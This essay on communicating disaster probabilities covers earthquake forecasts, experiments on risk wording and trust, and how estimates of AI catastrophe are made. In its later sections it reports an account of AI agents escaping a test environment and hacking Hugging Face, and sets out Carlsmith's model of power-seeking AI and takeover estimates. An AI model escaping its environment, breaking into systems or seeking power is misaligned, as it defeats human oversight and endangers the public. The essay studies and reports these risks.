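Official practice still varies a good deal, and Mizrahi and colleagues stress that setting up a forecasting system involves several difficult choices. One is whether to publish the results. Italy's geophysics institute built a system that calculates weekly probabilities nationwide, but for years it sent them to the Civil Protection Department instead of publishing them routinely. This arrangement was closer to the commission's advice on separating science from decisions than to its advice on continuous publication.

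The United States has been more open. In 2005 USGS began publishing hourly maps of the chance of strong shaking in California. After a magnitude 5.4 earthquake at Chino Hills, near Los Angeles, in July 2008, a map released 78 minutes later showed an area where that chance was more than ten times the background level. Three days later the area had shrunk noticeably as the earthquake's effect faded.

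A swarm near the southern end of the San Andreas Fault in September 2016 was closer to the situation in L'Aquila. California's emergency office announced that the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more on that part of the fault over the next week was between 0.03% and 1%, compared with about 0.02% in an ordinary week. The city of San Bernardino responded by briefly closing one building that was vulnerable to strong shaking, its city hall, much as van Stiphout and colleagues would have advised. No large earthquake followed.

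In New Zealand, the government research institute GNS Science published aftershock probabilities after the 2010 and 2011 earthquakes in the Christchurch area. Engineers also used longer-term forecasts to raise the design standards for rebuilding the city. The probabilities were relatively high and the new buildings would stand for decades, so even a modest change in the yearly risk was worth acting on.

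### Japan's advisories

Japan has gone furthest in telling its whole population about a small, temporary rise in earthquake risk. On 8 August 2024, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck off Miyazaki, in south-western Japan, at the edge of the Nankai Trough. This undersea fault zone has produced many of the country's worst earthquakes. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory that a huge earthquake there was more likely than usual. Officials put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more within a week at about one in several hundred. The official long-term estimate at the time was 70 to 80% over 30 years, or roughly 1 in 1,000 per week, so the risk was several times higher than usual.

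The government asked people to check their supplies and evacuation routes but otherwise carry on with daily life. Shoppers still emptied shelves of bottled water, railways slowed some bullet trains, and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida cancelled a trip to Central Asia. The resort town of Shirahama closed its beaches at the height of the summer season, at an estimated cost of 500 million yen. The advisory ended after a week without a huge earthquake.

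The second case followed an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 off Aomori, in the north, on 8 December 2025. Early the next morning, the agency issued an advisory under a separate system for the northern Pacific coast. The agency put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more within a week at about 1 in 100, roughly ten times the usual level. Officials told residents to be ready to leave at once, for example by sleeping in clothes they could go out in and keeping an emergency bag nearby, but did not ask them to evacuate in advance. Again, no earthquake of magnitude 8 or more followed.

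Neither outcome shows that the agency was wrong, but the December advice is easier to defend than closing the beaches at the resort of Shirahama. Sleeping in day clothes for a week is a small inconvenience and could save several minutes when a tsunami is approaching. Closing the beaches may still have been reasonable, since a crowd on a beach is unusually exposed to a tsunami, but the town should have compared the cost with the expected number of deaths avoided.

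News reports can easily omit the probability. In June 2026 the agency warned at an emergency press conference that strong shocks were possible within a week. RIA Novosti reported the warning under the headline *Жителей Японии предупредили о сильных землетрясениях в течение недели* (2026) ("Japan's residents warned about strong earthquakes within a week"), which gave no probability. In November, after an earthquake in Aichi Prefecture injured 24 people and renewed fears about the Nankai Trough, News On Japan ran the headline *Major Earthquake Could Strike Japan at Any Time*, which did not indicate whether the risk was higher than usual.

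The agency also runs an early warning system, which detects earthquakes that have already begun and alerts people before the strongest shaking arrives. On 16 October 2026 the system got an earthquake's location wrong and put its magnitude at 9.9. The agency cancelled the warning within minutes and apologized, but the alert temporarily disrupted trains, according to People's Daily Online's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026). The false alert was a technical error, whereas the 2024 and 2025 advisories were forecasts of an unlikely event that did not happen. Someone who received all three on the same phone could easily count them as three mistakes.

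### Whether to publish very small probabilities

One objection to publishing such forecasts is that they are useless, because a resident who learns that this week's chance is 0.03% instead of 0.003% may sensibly do nothing. Another is that they are harmful, because a resident who hears only that the danger has risen tenfold may panic, or may stop listening after several alarms. Constant attention to weekly changes could also distract people from strengthening weak houses, which is worthwhile whatever this week's figure is.

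Jordan and colleagues accepted part of this. They wrote that nobody had convincingly shown that short-term forecasts help civil protection more than long-term hazard maps do, and they considered strict building codes and strengthening old buildings the most effective measures. They still favoured publication because "information vacuums can spawn informal predictions and misinformation." L'Aquila is their best example, since residents worried by the swarm had Giuliani's alarms and De Bernardinis's reassurance but no official probability. Azarbakht and Douglas note in *Decision support system for community earthquake drills* (2022) that the Major Risks Commission lacked the means to assess and report the changing danger accurately. An established forecasting system would have given the experts a probability to discuss on 31 March and made it harder for officials to announce that there was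 no danger.

Amateur predictions still spread when official probabilities are available. Japan publishes some of the world's most detailed official forecasts, yet in 2025 a comic book's prophecy of a disaster that July frightened so many travellers that airlines in Hong Kong cut flights to Japan. Official figures can only give reporters and worried residents something to compare a prophecy with, and they are most useful when people already know them. In the New Madrid case, the official rebuttal came months after the prediction had spread.

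The fear that people will stop listening is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mixed. Shore points to Hawaii, where residents regularly receive tsunami warnings and, in his view, respond without cynicism. But tsunami warnings follow a real earthquake and usually end within hours, so people may tolerate them better than a vague warning that lasts a week. Douglas and Azarbakht cite the argument that even clumsy communication may be better for public trust than silence, because it respects people's right to know.

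The best reason to publish earthquake probabilities is that, as in L'Aquila, the same earthquake threatens people in weak houses far more than people in sound ones, and some families can leave home much more easily than others. A government that announces only "evacuate" or "stay" has to choose one threshold for all of them. If it publishes the probability along with advice for each type of building, households can weigh their own risk against the difficulty of leaving.

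## Experiments on how people understand small and uncertain probabilities

### Words such as "unlikely"

Publishing an earthquake probability helps a household only if the household understands it roughly as the forecaster meant it. Many people don't, especially when the forecaster uses words instead of numbers.

The best evidence comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, because it gives its probability terms fixed meanings. "Unlikely" means a probability below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1% (Verma, Howgego and Padma). The IPCC typically defines these terms in a separate appendix, which few readers will look up.

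In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues reported that American readers took the IPCC's probability terms to mean values closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. In 2014 they published a much larger test, in which more than 10,000 people in 24 countries estimated the probabilities conveyed by sentences from IPCC reports. Most took "very likely" to mean about 70%, although the IPCC means more than 90%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Only 27% of people read the terms as the IPCC intended, and adding the numbers to the text raised this to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. Adding the numbers helped most with the extreme terms, doubling the rate of correct readings.

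People also overestimated the low probabilities, so a forecaster who calls a disaster "very unlikely" may cause more worry than intended. Part of this error may come from the test itself, because people who are unsure what a phrase means tend to pick a number near the middle of the scale. But people did better when they saw the numbers, which shows that the wording caused at least part of the error. Even then, most people still misread the terms.

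Another drawback of "unlikely" is that it draws attention to the event not happening, while "a small probability" can describe the same number but draws attention to the event happening. *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025) describes a University of Essex study of more than 4,000 UK residents, in which some of the IPCC's terms made people think that scientists were divided or that their predictions were implausible.

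### Relative risks, frequencies and time windows

A reduction in risk can impress people more when it is described in relative rather than absolute terms. In 1993 David Malenka and colleagues asked 470 patients to choose between two equally effective medicines for an imaginary disease. They described one medicine's benefit as a relative reduction in risk and the other's as an absolute reduction. About 57% of the patients preferred the medicine described in relative terms, and 15% preferred the other. The study tested descriptions of benefits, not warnings, but "ten times the usual danger" probably impresses people for the same reason, since it leaves out how small the usual danger is.

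People also judge a risk differently depending on whether it is stated as a frequency or a percentage, and on the denominator used. In 1997 Kimihiko Yamagishi found that students rated a disease that kills 1,286 people in 10,000 as more dangerous than one that kills about 24 in 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly. In 2000 Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. 41% refused when told that 20 of every 100 similar patients would become violent, but only 21% refused when told that the patient had a 20% chance of becoming violent. Perhaps the first wording made them picture the violent patients. The clinicians' decisions were hypothetical, but the two studies suggest that anyone comparing several risks should use the same format and denominator for all of them.

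The length of the forecast period causes a different mistake. People think the event is more likely towards the end of the period and discount the risk today, according to *Interpretations of aftershock advice and probabilities after the 2013 Cook Strait earthquakes* (Doyle, McClure and colleagues, 2020). That study also tested whether adding a phrase about timing would correct this. Earlier research had found the same pattern with forecasts of volcanic eruptions, and *A tale of two cities* (McClure, Doyle and Velluppillai, 2015) looked for it with earthquakes and aftershocks, using expert forecasts and samples of 102 people in Wellington and 98 in Christchurch.

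Aftershock risk actually falls over the forecast period. Suppose officials issue a seven-day forecast one day after a large earthquake, and the aftershock rate is inversely proportional to the time since the earthquake. About 33% of the week's expected aftershocks will then come on the first day and only about 6% on the last. A resident who waits until the end of that week to move a heavy shelf will leave it in place through most of the danger.

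### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

Officials often fear that people will stop trusting them if they admit they are unsure. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others read the same estimate with either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

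Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, which is very small, and had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced it. The verbal caveat lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the people who produced it by 0.21. A caveat without a number may sound evasive or lead people to imagine a larger error than the statistician had in mind. The word "estimated" did not lower trust, but only because readers did not take it as a sign of uncertainty.

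The researchers repeated the test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% made the 3.9% unemployment rate seem less certain, but did not significantly reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.26. Only the caveat significantly reduced trust in the source.

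Kerr and colleagues then gave 2,309 people in the UK either the current number of daily deaths or a projection for the coming week. The projection was 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. Participants thought the projection was less certain than the current figure, but adding a range did not significantly reduce trust in either. This experiment is the closest of these to a forecast of disaster, although the projection covered only the next week of something already happening.

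Later research supports the view that admitting uncertainty usually does little harm but rarely increases trust. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. That average could still include people who gain trust and others who lose it. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, expected people to lose trust in a source that hedges evidence they already agree with, and found that the effect did depend on prior beliefs. Van der Bles and colleagues had found no such difference using immigration figures, so the role of prior beliefs is not settled.

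Admitting uncertainty helps when the first statement turns out to be wrong. *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 800 people read a fictitious health authority's announcement that there was no link between a new COVID-19 vaccine and inflammation of the heart muscle. Only some versions of the announcement admitted uncertainty. Participants then read new evidence that contradicted the announcement. Those who had read about the uncertainty lost less trust in the authority, and explaining the reasons for the uncertainty did no apparent harm, according to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024). De Bernardinis made the same kind of announcement in L'Aquila when he said there was no danger, and an earthquake then contradicted him.

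### Repeated false alarms

Tornado warnings provide some of the best field evidence on false alarms because American forecasters issue so many of them. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. Expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher where that share was one standard deviation higher. The simplest explanation is that people had stopped taking shelter, though places with many false alarms may also differ in ways the economists could not measure.

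In 2015 Joseph Trainor and colleagues surveyed residents and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But residents' beliefs about how often warnings were false did not match the actual rate, so they can hardly have been reacting to the rate itself. They may instead remember a few particular warnings, or copy neighbours who no longer take shelter.

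Stating a probability seems to help. In a laboratory task by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, also from 2015, participants repeatedly decided whether to pay to salt a town's roads overnight or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. A computer gave them advice that included false alarms. Slightly reducing the false alarms made no significant difference to whether participants followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast made them follow the advice more often and make better decisions. A participant told that the chance of freezing is 30% has less reason to feel misled if the roads don't freeze. But participants could also learn over many nights whether the forecasts were any good, which nobody can do with a rare catastrophe.

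### Messages about AI catastrophe

Critics often argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and some in the UK. Each participant saw five headlines about catastrophic risks, five about present harms, five about benefits, or no headlines.

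In the first and third experiments, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. One result, from the second experiment, favoured the critics: people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

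This is good evidence that a few headlines do not make individuals care less about present harms. It is much weaker evidence about legislatures and newspapers, which have limited time. A committee that holds a hearing on extinction cannot use the same afternoon for one on biased hiring software, whereas a survey respondent can call both dangers serious without having to choose between them.

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans repeated sets of four messages from a list of 18 in October 2025 and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The test measured how appealing people found the messages, not whether they believed them, and some of the researchers work for campaign groups that want to mobilize the public. Each theme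 also had only three messages, so one badly written message could lower a whole theme's score, as happened with mental health.

Warnings can still change some beliefs quickly. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles on severe AI risks. Afterwards they took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether their views about humans losing control of AI had changed. The researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which may explain some of the drop in confidence. If the drop is real, developers' warnings of catastrophe may reduce confidence in the testing they offer as a way to prevent it.

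Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event where Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The respondents' average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The survey had no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey of AI experts, found only a slight and inconclusive increase in concern after participants read about AI safety.

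AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes informal polls that show how unstable such estimates can be. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read an argument, and then estimated again. They gave much lower answers when they chose from a list of ranges than when they entered a number, perhaps because the list included "less than 1%". In the first poll, where counterarguments followed each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate and seven raised it. Without counterarguments, slightly more people raised their estimate than lowered it. Respondents rated a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, as the third most compelling of eleven.

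The argument that experts put the risk at around 5% was the least effective at raising people's estimates, possibly because the average respondent had initially estimated the risk at 24% and so found the expert figure reassuring.

None of these studies gave randomly chosen groups the same warning with different probabilities or from different speakers. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which describes focus groups from July and August 2026, comes closest to testing the effect of the speaker. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the three men with an account of how OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious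 reports that the second script was much more persuasive but gives no figures, and the scripts also differed in other ways.

These studies of AI risk mostly measured whether a message worried or persuaded people, whereas the climate and earthquake researchers examined whether people had understood the probability. A developer who wants to inform the public needs evidence of that understanding, and for AI risk there is hardly any.

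### From familiar hazards to an unfamiliar one

The findings about language probably apply to AI as well. "Unlikely" is just as vague in a sentence about AI as in one about floods, and someone who thinks the risk in a week-long earthquake forecast falls mostly at the end of the week may also think a risk "by 2035" falls mostly in 2035.

The findings about trust are less certain to apply to AI catastrophe, where an honest range might run from 2% to 30%. Van der Bles and colleagues tested one range that was nearly as wide in proportion, 17,000 to 215,000 for a fall in UK unemployment. It significantly reduced trust in the number when readers saw the range alone, but not when they also saw the central estimate of 116,000. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* reports that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones.

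An AI estimate also has weaker evidence behind it than an unemployment figure. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments, with 6,489 participants, on how people react to labels describing the quality of evidence. When a label called the evidence weak or uncertain, people trusted the information less and used it less in their decisions. A label calling it strong had no significantly different effect than no label. People therefore seem to assume that evidence is good unless told otherwise. A developer who gives a figure for AI catastrophe without explaining that it is a personal judgement benefits from that assumption.

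Experience also affects how people understand a risk. People in Wellington know what an earthquake feels like and what they can do about one. But in the second round of Engagious's focus groups, people compared the AI incident to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. Most listeners also have no AI equivalent of going to the basement and can respond only by voting, campaigning or avoiding a product, so they can't easily compare the burden of a precaution with the loss it would prevent.

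False alarms would also look different for AI, because a warning may last for decades, whereas a tornado warning ends within the hour. The nearest thing to a false alarm would be a forecast date that passes without a catastrophe. Many people will probably count that as a mistake, even if the stated chance of catastrophe was only 10%.

### A sample statement, rewritten

In September 2026 Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared a one-in-10 estimate of AI catastrophe to an aircraft maker's head of safety giving passengers the same odds before takeoff. A typical statement of this kind might be:

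> "There's a one-in-10 chance that AI ends in catastrophe, though nobody really knows."

Here is a clearer version, with invented figures:

> "I think there is about a 10% chance, with a range of 2% to 30%, that AI will cause more than a million deaths between now and the end of 2035. For the next twelve months, I would say 1%. These figures are my own judgement, because there are no past cases to count, and other experts disagree with them. Until we know more, companies should let outsiders test each new model before releasing it."

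| Change | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| A range instead of "nobody really knows" | Strong for official statistics, if the central estimate appears too, but untested for AI risk |
| A separate figure for the next twelve months | People do discount the early part of a period, but this particular remedy is a guess |
| "10%" instead of "one in 10" | Frequencies can sound more alarming, and with only one world there is no group of ten to count |
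| "More than a million deaths" instead of "catastrophe" | No experiment, but without it nobody can say what the 10% refers to |
| An admission that the figures are a personal judgement | Will probably reduce trust, as Schneider and colleagues found, but listeners need it to judge the number |
| A recommended precaution | Weak: in one Canadian study of an imaginary risk in tap water, it raised trust in the government only marginally |

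The new version leaves out the Hugging Face incident, although a real incident persuaded Engagious's conservatives. The incident shows that AI agents can break into a company's systems, but it gives little indication of whether the chance of a million deaths is 2% or 30%. The new version is also too long for a headline. Reporters will probably quote only the first sentence, so the speaker should put the probability, the harm and the date there.

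## How estimates of AI catastrophe have been made, 2008 to 2026

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in 2008, some people feared that its collisions could destroy the Earth. Scientists had calculated that the risk was negligible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked how far anyone should trust such a calculation. They pointed out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so an overall estimate has to include the chance that it isn't:

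P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

- X means that the catastrophe happens, and A means that the argument is sound.
- P(X) is the overall probability of the catastrophe.
- P(X|A) is its probability if the argument is sound, which is the only figure a safety report can calculate.
- P(A) is the chance that the argument is sound, and P(not A) is the chance that it has a serious flaw.
- P(X|not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

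Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument fails, and a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe if it does. The case where the argument holds then adds about 1 in a billion to the reader's estimate, and the case where it fails adds 1 in a million. The total is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument fails.

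Arguments probably fail more often than 1 time in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that medical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. An argument can have a mistake in its theory, model or arithmetic. NASA, for example, lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A second, independent argument makes a conclusion much more reliable, because both arguments would have to fail.

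The correction nearly always raises a tiny estimate, since almost any other figure would be higher, but it can raise or lower an estimate of 10%. If the argument for 10% has a 30% chance of being unsound, the overall estimate falls to about 7% if the risk in the unsound case is 1%, and rises to 19% if that risk is 40%. The formula therefore gives good reason to distrust claims that an AI catastrophe is practically impossible, but it cannot show whether 10% is too high or too low.

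### Surveys of researchers

The simplest way to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe is to ask the people who work on AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Different respondents received different versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
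|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate was 10% when the question mentioned losing control and 5% when it did not. The means differed less, and people tend to answer in round numbers, which can make a median jump from 5% to 10%. Mentioning loss of control may also have made the disaster easier to imagine. The means were far above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures, so a journalist could accurately report either that the typical researcher says 5% or that researchers say 16% on average.

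Wording has changed other answers much more. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, researchers' median date for human-level AI shifted by more than 69 years depending on whether the question described machines that could do most human jobs or the full automation of labour. In a related study, college graduates who first saw the odds of some other unlikely events gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower than those asked in another format. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less affected by the format.

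Estimates also depend on who responds. Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part. When Kestin and Soares put almost the same question to their audience at Harvard, the median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the views of 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. Their median estimate of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

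One commenter on that survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook, given them memos to read and then polled them. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. That is a fair reply about the memos, but it does not address selection, since people who think the risk is tiny seldom make a career of reducing it. No group is obviously neutral, because selection can also lower estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, so some of them may give low figures because they have not considered the arguments.

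These problems also affect the panel of 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed in late 2025. On average, the experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), the highest figure for any of the 24 risks. The interval shows only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, and does not account for the possibility that such experts are wrong together. The experts still gave five of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in a future where companies and governments take practical precautions.

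### Forecasting tournaments

Tournament organizers try to improve on surveys by recruiting people with a record of accurate forecasting and making everyone explain their reasons. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes its two groups: specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and superforecasters (generalists who had predicted short-term events unusually well).

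The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The participants debated for months and could revise their forecasts, but the gap hardly narrowed.

The institute investigated the reasons in a smaller study, published in 2024, of 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds, but the best one was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The two sides mostly disagreed about how the world would change after 2030, which the evidence available in 2024 could not settle. They also started from different comparisons. Someone who starts from the long history of human survival will demand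 much stronger evidence for a 20% risk than someone who starts from what happened to other animals when humans became more capable than them.

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Its experts include economists, policy researchers and computer scientists. Computer scientists made up 63 of the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The panel answered questions for the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) between 19 May and 10 June 2026. One question was about a catastrophe in which AI causes more than 10% of the people alive to die within five years.

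| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference between the two rows as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is about twelvefold. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Experts who thought that even rapid progress would probably not kill so many people often expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to act.

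The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15% by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave 21.5% to a single risk over about the same period, even though its threshold for deaths was a million instead of 50. Saeri and colleagues also counted harms such as the collapse of democracy, which may explain some of the difference, but the answers of these two large expert panels, questioned less than a year apart, are still hard to reconcile.

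### Chains of steps and risk models

Another method divides the path to catastrophe into steps and estimates each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. The best-known example is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who in 2021 estimated the risk that AI systems would seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. His steps, slightly simplified, were:

1. People can build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level (65%).
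2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build safe ones than unsafe ones that still seem attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the unsafe ones seek power in harmful ways (65%).
5. They succeed in disempowering nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. This is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Separating the steps helps critics say exactly which one they reject. But small changes to every step can change the product a lot. If each probability were ten percentage points lower, the product would be under 2%, and if each were ten points higher (with the last capped at 100%), it would be nearly 13%. The estimate also covers only one route to disaster. *Existential risk from AI survey results* notes that it is therefore not directly comparable with estimates that cover other scenarios or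 longer periods.

For narrower harms, analysts can use measured quantities in the steps. Suppose 1,000 criminal groups each attempt 20 computer break-ins a year, 5% of the attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000, for a yearly loss of $200 million. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the loss becomes $640 million. Analysts can test each assumption separately, for instance by measuring how much an AI model helps people attack a practice network.

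Forecasters can also check their estimates of such harms against published figures. The FBI reported almost $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. LEAP's median expert expects reported losses in 2031 to be $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. But nobody has data on attacks that kill a million people, so a model fitted to ordinary fraud gives little guidance on catastrophe.

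### How the forecasters have done

By 2025, the organisers of the 2022 tournament knew the answers to 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* shows that both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
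|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists did better on all four questions, and the Olympiad result alone favours them by a factor of nearly four. The same improvement in language models produced all four results, so they are not independent.

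The superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress are a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume slow progress, but they do not establish the right probability of extinction. They give some reason to think the superforecasters' estimate of extinction was also too low, because anyone who expects powerful AI to arrive late will also expect less danger from it this century. However, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and specialists in climate technology overestimated progress in their own field by more than the superforecasters did. The institute also found no significant correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks.

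A more recent group predicted AI capabilities more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the predictions of 421 people, three-quarters of whom thought human-level AI had more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Their median forecast for the best score on the hardest mathematics benchmark was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. Their forecast was too low for a cybersecurity benchmark (62%, against an actual 82%) and slightly too high for a programming one.

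They were much less accurate about effects outside the laboratory. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. But they overestimated public concern about technology roughly threefold. A forecaster can therefore be right about how capable AI becomes and still be wrong about its effects on the world, and an estimate of catastrophe depends on those effects.

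Forecasters who are accurate in general may still be inaccurate about disasters. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some of the areas with the largest consequences. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. He considers it an open problem whether they can also handle conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. LEAP's estimates for slow and rapid progress are conditional in this way.

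### The public numbers of 2025 and 2026

Individuals have also given figures, often without explaining how they reached them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". He gave no date and did not define the outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that he had earlier given a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". It is unclear whether he meant the same event both times, and therefore whether his estimate had changed.

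Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI, when he spoke in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In the lectures, which *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes at length, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals being in charge, with humans no longer able to stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

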